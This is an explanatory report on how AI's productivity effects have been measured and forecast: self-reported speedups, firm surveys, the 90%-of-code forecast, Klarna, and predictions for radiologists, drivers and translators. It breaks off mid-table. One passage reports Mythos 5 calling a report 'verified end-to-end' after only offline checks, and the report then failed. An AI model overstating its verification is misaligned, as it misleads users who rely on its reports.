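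The best-known figure comes from another survey in the same system card. Technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI at all, and the geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very large answers, was about 4x. The card omits the survey's wording and number of respondents, though METR describes it as a 130-person Slack poll. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it fitted the company's own experience, but cautioned that faster individual work does not speed up research by the same amount.

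*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for leaving unclear what people had estimated. A fourfold "productivity uplift" could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because extra people have to coordinate, or that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The author guesses, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as making everyone about 1.55 times as fast, and thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it nearer to 1.5x than 4x.

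These figures may be compatible. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is the gain on new tasks. A 4x gain on new tasks can accompany a much smaller gain in value, as the example of the engineer with the fivefold speed-up shows. METR also wrote, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, that the 4x reports may have been too high, though it had not examined Anthropic's method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, describes internal measures that combine productivity estimates with records of use and output, and reports that AI mostly sped up engineering, with less effect on research judgement. Anthropic withheld most of the figures for competitive reasons.

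### Why self-reports run high

Task substitution is the best-supported explanation for why people's speed multipliers exceed their gains in value. It can't explain the 2025 trial, however, because developers there defined each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. They misjudged how long those fixed tasks would have taken, so something else must also inflate self-reports.

People may feel they are saving time when they are actually saving effort. A direct test would have people rate the effort of each task and compare those ratings with errors in their time estimates, but none of these studies did this. Effort could also lead people to misjudge in the other direction, since a task they now dread doing by hand may take much longer that way.

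People may also remember AI's successes better than its failures. The Copilot logs fit this explanation, because users' ratings followed the moments when they accepted a suggestion. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview fits too. In the first weeks of use, employees credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic checked them and found that each was real but smaller than it had first appeared, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would not have noticed any contributions that people had undervalued. Neither case measured memory directly, and both are equally consistent with people making a quick judgement and never revising it.

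The time people spend checking AI's work is easier to document. In one session reported by Anthropic, an employee asked Mythos Preview for a technical tutorial, found four factual errors, twice requested a fact-check, and still found mistakes afterwards. In another, Mythos 5 described a rebuilt report as "verified end-to-end" after only offline checks, and the report failed as soon as the user ran it. These examples show that checking takes time, but not that people leave that time out when they estimate their savings.

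In screen recordings from the 2025 trial, developers spent about 9% of their AI-assisted time reviewing and correcting AI output. If they had forgotten all of that time when they estimated their savings, it would explain only about a quarter of the gap between the 20% they thought they had saved and the 19% they had lost. If they had also forgotten the time spent waiting for AI, the two together would explain about two-fifths.

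### Gains that timing misses

Timing tasks can also understate how much AI helps, especially when agents work in parallel. Suppose a developer gives two agents one job each, and each job would take the developer an hour without AI. Each agent takes an hour and needs 15 minutes of the developer's attention. If the developer records an hour for each job, AI appears to have saved no time. But both jobs were finished within one hour, a 2x gain, and they took only 30 minutes of the developer's attention, a 4x gain if the developer spent the rest of the hour on something useful. Asking for active working time avoids this problem only if developers can keep track of it, which some in METR's later trial found hard.

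Some of the benefit may also be better work, such as extra tests or documentation. The minutes spent on these additions reduce the measured time savings, and timing a task doesn't measure the improvement in quality.

A trial that fixes the tasks in advance also leaves out work that became worth doing only because of AI. Timing the ten reports would have missed the analyst's dashboard, which was worth a day. Such work may be getting more substantial. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. However, it based the values on comparisons with freelance job postings, and what a freelancer charges for a dashboard is not what it is worth to someone who would never have hired a freelancer.

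METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about value, and define the term carefully. It reasons that people who decide how much to spend on AI may judge its benefits more accurately than the employees who use it, though METR asked the 48 founders and managers in its own survey only about their own work.

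## What managers and AI companies expected inside firms

Managers can see what a whole firm finishes, while most workers who estimate their own time savings cannot. But a manager who turns a time saving into a forecast of output has to allow for all the work that AI leaves unchanged. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the speed multiplier for the whole is

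1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the earlier example of a programmer who spends 30% of the week on code and halves that time, f = 0.3 and s = 2, so the overall speedup is 1 / (0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18x. Writing code ten times as fast would raise the speedup only to 1.37x, and writing it instantly to 1.43x, because the other 70% of the week would remain.

Even these figures hold only if the other work doesn't grow. In a 40-hour week, doubling the speed of coding saves 6 hours. If colleagues need 3 extra hours to check the AI's code, the multiplier falls to 1.08x, and if they need 6, there is no gain.

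### More code, little more software

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) measured pass-through at 718 firms, using records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity, and covered code changes, assigned tasks, calendars and AI tool use.

Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could compare changes at a firm after adoption with changes over the same months at firms that had not adopted it. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if both sets of firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton think they would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption for reasons that have little to do with a firm's growth. Their argument is plausible, but random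 assignment would provide stronger evidence. If better-run firms both adopted AI earlier and grew faster, the study would overstate AI's effect on output.

| Outcome | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 5% more | 23% more |
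| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant; more than 12% ruled out |
| All employees | no significant change | no change; a fall of more than 2.9% ruled out |
| Engineers | no significant change | no change; a fall of more than 13.8% ruled out |

The rise in commits was the only statistically significant coding gain from assistants, which suggest code as a person types or chats. All three gains from agents were statistically significant.

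Finished output rose by at most 12% while the amount of code rose by 30%, so at most about 40% of the increase in code passed through to finished output. Counting finished tasks would understate the gain if tasks had become bigger, but Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer and found no change in the average predicted time.

Amdahl's law alone could explain a result this small. If coding is 30% of the work and agents make it 1.3 times as fast, the overall gain is about 7%, which is too small for the study to have detected. But Chen and Stratton also found direct signs of a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

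Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and found much larger coding gains than Chen and Stratton did, though the gains shrank similarly on the way to a finished product. Autocomplete tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180%, but the gain fell to 50% for the number of projects and 30% at the next stage. Their estimates are higher partly because they followed individual developers, whereas Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, including employees who may hardly have used the tools.

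Firms with long experience of AI run into the same limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review had become the bottleneck. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

### Forecasts of AI use

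Managers should find it easier to predict whether their firm will use AI at all, since they make that decision themselves. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a good test of this because it asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months.

Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), compared the forecasts with firms' later answers. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and most recently close to what they expected. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that the forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. An error of that size is small when a fifth of firms use AI, but it is large for the survey's first months, when, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in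 Real Time*, the share of firms using AI was only 3.7% in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024.

TechInformed, a business technology site, reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in the last quarter of 2025, firms forecast a share of a little over 20%, and the actual share two quarters later was a little over 21%. Both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that in early 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use had reached that level by the end of June.

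Firms anticipated when adoption would speed up. EIG, an economic policy think tank, notes that expected use started rising in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the beginning of 2025.

These are errors in a national average, where one firm's abandoned plan can offset another's unplanned purchase. Accuracy varied greatly by industry, and firms in finance and professional services were still underestimating their use of AI in late 2025.

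The wording of the survey matters even more. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions", which almost doubled reported use. Earlier forecasts would look far too low if scored against the new question, but only because the wording changed. The gap between surveys is even larger. In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), 78% of American firms reported using AI in November 2025, more than four times the Census figure of 18% the following month.

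### Forecasts of hiring and layoffs

Each August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in its region how AI has affected their workforce in the past six months and what effects they expect in the next six. It published the answers in Liberty Street Economics' *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The table covers service firms. The first row shows a share of all firms, and the other rows show shares of firms that use AI or plan to use it.

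| Service firms | Expected in 2024 | Reported in 2025 | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |
| Lay off workers because of AI | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers because of AI | not asked | 12% | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hire more workers because of AI | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrain workers | 53% | just over a third | nearly half | just over a third |

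The forecasts and reports cover different half-years. Firms surveyed in August 2024 forecast their AI use through February 2025, but the next survey covered the six months after that. Because AI use was rising quickly, this mismatch makes the forecasts look less accurate than they were. The midpoint between the 25% of service firms using AI in 2024 and the 40% using it in 2025 is about 32%, which is what firms had expected. The same calculation for the following year gives about 50%, so the forecast of 44% was somewhat low.

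The mismatch could also hide layoffs, because firms that cut jobs in the autumn and winter after a survey might have nothing to report the next August. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap two years in a row, since firms overestimated layoffs by a factor of 12 and then by a factor of about 3.

The service firms' forecasts were also less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. In August 2025, 1% of the service firms using AI had laid people off and 12% had hired fewer people. Repeating those figures for 2026 would have been off by 3 percentage points on both measures, while the firms' forecasts were off by 9 and nearly 10. For retraining, assuming no change would have been almost exactly right.

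In 2024 firms also overestimated how many would hire extra people and how many would retrain staff, so excessive gloom about jobs can't account for these errors. They seem to have expected AI to change their workforce faster than it did, in either direction. Many firms may have found little to reorganise. Among firms that had adopted AI, the median share of workers using it in 2026 was 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to support workers' tasks.

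All of these figures count firms, so a company that lays off two people weighs as much as one that lays off two thousand. They show how common layoffs are but give little idea of how many jobs AI has eliminated.

### What executives expect by 2028

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the size of AI's effects.

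| Effect of AI on the executive's own firm | Past three years | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (sales per employee) | 0.29% higher | 1.4% higher |
| Employment | about zero | 0.7% lower |
| Executives reporting or expecting no effect on productivity | 89% | 60% |
| Executives reporting or expecting no effect on employment | more than 90% | 63% |

Executives therefore expected nearly five times as large a productivity gain from AI over the next three years as they had seen over the last three. Together with the expected fall in employment, this gain implies about 0.8% more output. American executives expected a larger productivity gain, of 2.3%, and expected employment to be 1.2% lower. American employees who were asked the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

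The averages are less precise than they look, because executives chose from five broad categories. Yotzov and colleagues counted every answer of "more than 5%" as 7.5%. About 12% of executives expected a productivity gain of more than 5%, and if they meant 15%, the overall average would be about 2.3%.

Nobody can check these forecasts before the end of 2028. Yotzov and colleagues found some reassurance in the same panels' year-ahead forecasts of their own sales and employment, which closely matched what happened. That skill may not carry over to AI. Executives can base a sales forecast on order books and last year's accounts, then check it against later accounts. To estimate AI's effect, they have to imagine how the firm would perform without AI, now and in three years, which no accounts can show them.

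In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years, but by the following winter they expected a 1.4% cut. They said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. The New York survey suggests this is the more likely way for AI to reduce employment, although firms there also overestimated how much they would cut hiring.

### Whether AI wrote 90% of the code

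AI companies make bolder forecasts than their customers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the best known on 10 March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He expected a world "in three to six months", or by September 2025, in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and said AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

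Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it, and the verdict depends on both.

| Code counted | Around the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | about 30% at Microsoft | about 30% in early 2026 |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | about 50% | more than 80% in May 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | probably closer to 90% than 50% | more than 90% by mid-2026 |
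| Code merged by some Anthropic teams | about 90% | |

For the industry as a whole, the forecast was clearly wrong. Microsoft's chief executive gave the company's figure in April 2025, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. Nolan also cites a study in *Science*, which estimated that AI had written about 29% of American programmers' Python functions on GitHub. The figure for early 2026 comes from DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, which averaged developers' own estimates at more than 500 organisations. DX reported in its next quarterly analysis that the share had nearly doubled, but even 60% would be well short of 90%.

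*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 widely used open-source code repositories for commits that credited an AI tool. The share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are a lower bound on AI use because many developers don't disclose it, so the elevenfold growth is more informative than the level.

Amodei's forecast looks more accurate under the narrower readings. The estimates for Anthropic around the deadline come from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published in October 2025, and rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The essay judged the forecast by merged code, which is what people usually mean when they talk about how much code an engineer writes. It guessed that Anthropic would reach 90% after 9 to 15 months, instead of the 3 to 6 that Amodei had forecast.

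An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan in January 2026 that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% of merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic was still not reporting 90% on this measure.

Amodei gave no probability. Redwood Research suggested reading his forecast as about 65% confidence that AI would write 90% of code within six months. If the forecast is read as referring to merged code, that gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received.

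In October 2025 Amodei nevertheless called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it applied to many teams and not uniformly. Journalists were careless too, as when Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, turned the twelve-month remark into a definite prediction that AI would write all code.

A more consequential mistake was to assume that writing 90% of the code meant doing 90% of programmers' work. Amodei had said in the original answer that people would still have to specify what to build and judge whether a design was secure. In Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei called the share of lines "a very weak criterion". Having AI do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish would be a much stronger criterion, and a 90% fall in demand for engineers would be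 stronger still.

Amodei estimated in the same interview that coding models sped up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15–20% overall, up from 5% six months earlier. Amdahl's law gives about the same figure if AI doubles the speed of 30% of the work. AI could therefore write most of a company's code while speeding up its work by less than a fifth. Employment data also suggest a limited effect. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that the number of software developers in the United States reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026.

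### Klarna's AI assistant

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents and forecast that the assistant would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. That December, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs that people do, and that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier.

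In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept the assistant, although many commentators concluded that the AI had failed. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. If those figures are right, the assistant was handling more work than originally claimed. However, they all come from Klarna, and the number of agents is a measure of workload that doesn't show how many people lost their jobs. The claim that AI could take over the whole job was wrong. The assistant could answer most enquiries, but in some of the others customers wanted a person, and the company had underestimated how much those cases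 mattered.

### Late forecasts and wrong ones

Firms' forecasts of their own AI use were about right, with small errors in both directions. Outsiders' forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, and forecasts of layoffs and reduced hiring were too high. Output has been measured, but hardly any forecasts of it are old enough to score. Little of the increase in code at software firms led to more output, which shows only that anyone who expected output to rise in line with code would have been wrong.

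This pattern makes sense if adopting AI mostly requires a decision to buy it, while changing headcount also requires the firm to reorganise work, get past bottlenecks such as review, and decide it doesn't want the extra output. A forecaster who knows that a firm will adopt AI still knows little about whether it will need fewer people.

Some of these errors were about timing. If Amodei's forecast is read as being about merged code, the share at Anthropic moved steadily towards 90%, so he was wrong about the date but probably right about the eventual level. The same may turn out to be true of the whole industry. Similarly, if his later warning about entry-level jobs missed its date, that would be much weaker evidence against it than a trend in the opposite direction.

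Layoffs show no similar movement toward the forecasts. The share of AI-using service firms in the New York region that reported layoffs went from 10% in 2024 to 1% and then 4%, while the forecasts stayed at 12% to 13%. Three readings are too few to show whether the predicted layoffs are late or will never happen. If every missed forecast counts as late, no forecast can be wrong, so a forecaster who moves the date should also say what result would be evidence against the predicted outcome itself.

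Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice a year, so the executives' forecasts for 2028 could be checked early. If the expected 1.4% productivity gain arrives evenly, about half of it should have appeared by mid-2027. If nine in ten executives still report no effect by then, the gain will at least be behind schedule.

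## Occupations that were forecast to shrink before 2022

Nobody can check the executives' forecasts until 2028, but some predictions about whole occupations are already ten years old. The most famous is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to the podcast Data Skeptic, Hinton called it "just completely obvious" that in five years deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists, but added that "it might be ten years". He was therefore predicting that this would happen by 2021, or by 2026 at the latest.

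The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over image-based diagnosis, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, who pays them and how many scans patients need. Gans recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, objected. Some people in medicine agreed with Hinton. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official American job counts, quotes a paper in a leading radiology publication warning that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

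The prediction about reading images was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most looked for one condition in one type of image, and about 60% dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. A model's accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. A model that handles many conditions at once is closer to what Hinton had in mind. One appeared in *Science* in 2026, and 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls it the world's first general-purpose imaging AI at expert level. If that description is right, the capability arrived around the end of Hinton's ten years.

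Forecasters in 2016 already had evidence that good test results might not carry over to hospitals. American regulators had approved software for spotting breast cancer in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Mousa reports that in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the clinics using the software performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many of those who saw the prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one was clear.

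Hospitals now use AI widely, though mostly as an assistant. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of British radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, but that it was not yet reducing radiologists' workload overall. Drafting reports was the most helpful use, but only 24% of the departments using AI for this said it reduced their workload. Antonopoulos describes greater benefits at a network of 20 imaging centres, where 91% of radiologists had used AI and results for knee scans came back 16% faster. However, faster results may not save radiologists time if AI mainly shortens the wait.

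American figures for jobs, training and pay have all risen.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients | 30,723 in 2014 | 36,024 in 2023 | 17% more |
| Training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,129 in 2022 | 1,239 in 2026 | 10% more |
| Average pay, before inflation | about $350,000 in 2015 | $571,000 in 2025 | about 60% more |

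The headcounts come from Imaging Technology News (2024). HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* (2025) gives 37,482 for 2023, also from Medicare enrolment, so the exact number depends on who counts as a radiologist. The training figures add together the two entry years listed by AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. Hospitals filled 98% of the 2026 places, but interest may be weakening, since Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports fewer applicants that year. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (2026) gives the latest pay figure. It also reports that 7,469 radiology jobs were advertised in May 2026, about a fifth of them for more than 60 days.

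Imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, are also in demand. Jones (2026) reported in November, in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, that the San Francisco Bay Area had about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size would normally have.

### Why better image reading did not reduce the number of radiologists

A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, cited by Mousa, found that they spent 36% of their time reading images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and deciding which scans to perform. If AI had read every image instantly and nothing else had changed, their work would have fallen by 36%. But American caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the other tasks grew in proportion, AI that read every image instantly would have left 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80 of the original work, a fall of only a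 fifth.

That calculation depends heavily on the 36%. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home, reading scans all day and rarely speaking to patients. For someone who spends 90% of their time reading, instant AI would remove nearly all the work, and 25% more scans would hardly matter. Nobody seems to have repeated the time study for the whole profession, so the share of time spent reading could be much higher today.

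Rules on payment and liability also keep a doctor involved. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Software that works without a doctor must meet a stricter approval standard, including proof that it will reject images it can't handle. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that AI makes on its own, because one faulty program could harm many patients. A hospital might therefore still have to pay a radiologist even if it buys software that reads scans just as well.

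Making scans cheaper and faster to read can also increase the number that doctors order. If AI cuts a radiologist's time per scan by 20% and doctors then order 25% more scans, radiologists' total workload stays the same. Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists at a Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, and nobody lost their job. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. More recent growth in caseloads is weaker evidence that AI increases demand, because the population has also aged and more people have gained insurance.

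Hinton now accepts much of this. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had overlooked how demand would grow. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that a year earlier he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but does not know whether there will be fewer radiologists.

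He also now remembers the forecast differently. In 2026 he said he had made it in a lecture at a hospital, but Gans and Data Skeptic both place it at the conference. He also remembered predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans after five years, which is a stronger claim than the recorded one, that AI would read scans better than radiologists.

Gans's own book on AI, *Prediction Machines*, was more accurate than Hinton. It listed five roles that would remain for people in medical imaging, such as choosing which image to take and overriding the machine. But it left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles, which made its forecast harder to prove wrong than Hinton's.

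Gans thinks the case of radiology should reassure other workers, because it looked like one of the easiest jobs to automate. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* replies that few occupations have so much legal protection. In its sample of ten AI radiology products, there were none that a patient could legally buy and use without a doctor. The essay adds that the number of training places limits the supply of radiologists, so a drop in demand might reduce their pay without reducing their numbers. Their pay has risen, which makes such a drop unlikely. Radiologists' legal protection is a good reason not to assume that programmers or translators, who lack it, will fare as well.

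### Truck and taxi drivers

Forecasts about driving at first underestimated the technology and later overestimated it. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. Six years later, Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous, as Frey and Osborne point out in *The Future of Employment* (2013).

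In 2016, Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride-hailing service in 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide most of the company's rides within five years. Both were wrong, as human drivers still provided nearly all ride-hailing trips in 2021. In December 2016, President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. The estimate had no date and included jobs that would change but not disappear, so it could not be disproved with employment figures.

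Driverless vehicles did arrive later in some places. Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. By 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

The number of heavy truck drivers has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1.80 million heavy truck driving jobs in the United States in 2008, 2.03 million in 2019 and about 2.2 million in 2024. Taxi driving is harder to track because many drivers are self-employed and work part-time through apps. Driverless taxis may already have reduced drivers' work in the cities where they operate, but a national count probably wouldn't show it.

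Some of the larger estimates also counted people whose work was less suited to automation. The bureau notes that writers often cited about three million jobs, including those of delivery drivers who also sell goods. Only 1.7 million were heavy-truck jobs, and some of those involved driving cement mixers, for example, instead of making long motorway journeys.

Drivers' other tasks explain less of their steady employment than radiologists' other tasks do, because driving takes up most of a driver's day. Partly automating driving saves little labour. AI that reads half of a hospital's scans can free up a radiologist's time, but a truck that drives itself for 95% of a journey still needs somebody in the cab for the rest. Driver employment can therefore stay flat for years while the technology improves, then fall quickly once a vehicle can complete whole journeys alone. The steady headcount so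 far is weak evidence about what will happen after that point.

### Translators

Part of the predicted effect on translation did appear, but the headcount alone does not show it. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose from 50,900 in 2008 to 76,100 in 2018, an increase of 49%, compared with the 22% that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected. Globalisation increased the demand for translation while machine translation was improving.

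The spread of Google Translate slowed the growth of translators' employment, according to research by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey summarised in the encyclopaedia article *Carl Benedikt Frey*. Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets where people used Google Translate to different extents. They estimated that between 2010 and 2023 translators gained about 28,000 fewer jobs than they would have without it, which is a large number for an occupation with 77,400 jobs in 2019. The comparison wasn't a randomised trial, so places where people use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, such as how much they trade with other countries.

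The effect also began before AI could match a professional translator. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, and most of the period Frey studied came before AI reached that level. Many customers evidently wanted only a rough idea of what a text meant. They could use an imperfect translation without anyone's permission, but a patient can't replace a radiologist's report with a rough one.

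### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey also co-wrote the best-known study of jobs at risk, *The Future of Employment*, with the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne. They concluded that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They reached that figure in five steps.

1. They took 702 occupations from O*NET, an American government database that describes what each job involves.
2. With other machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt most confident about.
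3. They described every occupation with nine O*NET variables for abilities that they thought computers would find difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
4. They trained a classifier on the 70 labels. It learned how the nine variables related to the labels and gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
5. They called a probability above 70% high risk, and added up the number of people employed in those occupations.

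The last step means that 47% is not an expected share of jobs lost. In an economy with two occupations of equal size, one with a probability of 72% and the other 68%, the method would put 50% of employment at high risk, because it counts all of the first occupation and none of the second. If both probabilities fell by three points, the figure would drop to zero.

Frey and Osborne estimated whether computers could do the work, not when jobs would disappear. Handel, a researcher at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, quotes their study's time span as "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate whether employers would find automation worthwhile, how demand would change or how many new jobs would appear. In response to critics, they have stressed that they estimated the potential scope of automation and did not predict mass unemployment.

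Their answer is fair, but it means the 47% can't be checked against outcomes. Many readers treated it as a forecast anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared it with a 47% fall in jobs over 20 years, which would require employment to shrink by about a quarter each decade. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of jobs, declined that fast between 1999 and 2018.

The hand labels have attracted the most criticism. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* argues that choosing the occupations everyone felt sure about doesn't remove bias, since everyone may be wrong in the same way. It also notes that the researchers labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet the classifier gave them a 94% probability of being automatable. Treating an occupation as a single unit matters even more. Hyee describes a later approach that took more account of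 the tasks workers do and put only 10% of American jobs at high risk, and 14% on average across countries.

### Whether the risk scores predicted job growth

The ranking of jobs by risk can be tested even if the 47% figure can't be. If the ranking was accurate, jobs with higher risk scores should have grown more slowly than the rest.

In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Georgieff and Milanez compared employment growth in high-risk and low-risk jobs. They used labour force surveys covering 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and by 18% in low-risk ones. Employment in high-risk jobs therefore ended the period about 10% lower than if it had grown as fast as in low-risk jobs. Total employment still rose in every country, and it did not grow more slowly in countries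 with more jobs at risk. The gap between high-risk and low-risk jobs may also have causes other than automation, such as rising demand for health care and education, where jobs tend to be rated low risk.

Tests of Frey and Osborne's own scores were less favourable. *Behind the headline number* found that the scores predicted changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018 no better than an older, simpler measure of how routine each job was. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, found that occupations with higher scores were only slightly more likely to lose jobs.

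The ranking also looks poor for the occupations in this section. The study gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% probability of automation, taxi drivers 89%, translators 38%, and physicians and surgeons less than 1%. The clearest effect so far has been on translators, whom the study rated less likely to be automated than either group of drivers. These occupations are too few to judge a ranking of 702, but they illustrate that technical difficulty can be a poor guide to which workers AI affects first.

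### Forecasts with a number and a date

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead. It compared its projections for 2018, made from 2008 data, with actual employment in occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change | Projected headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
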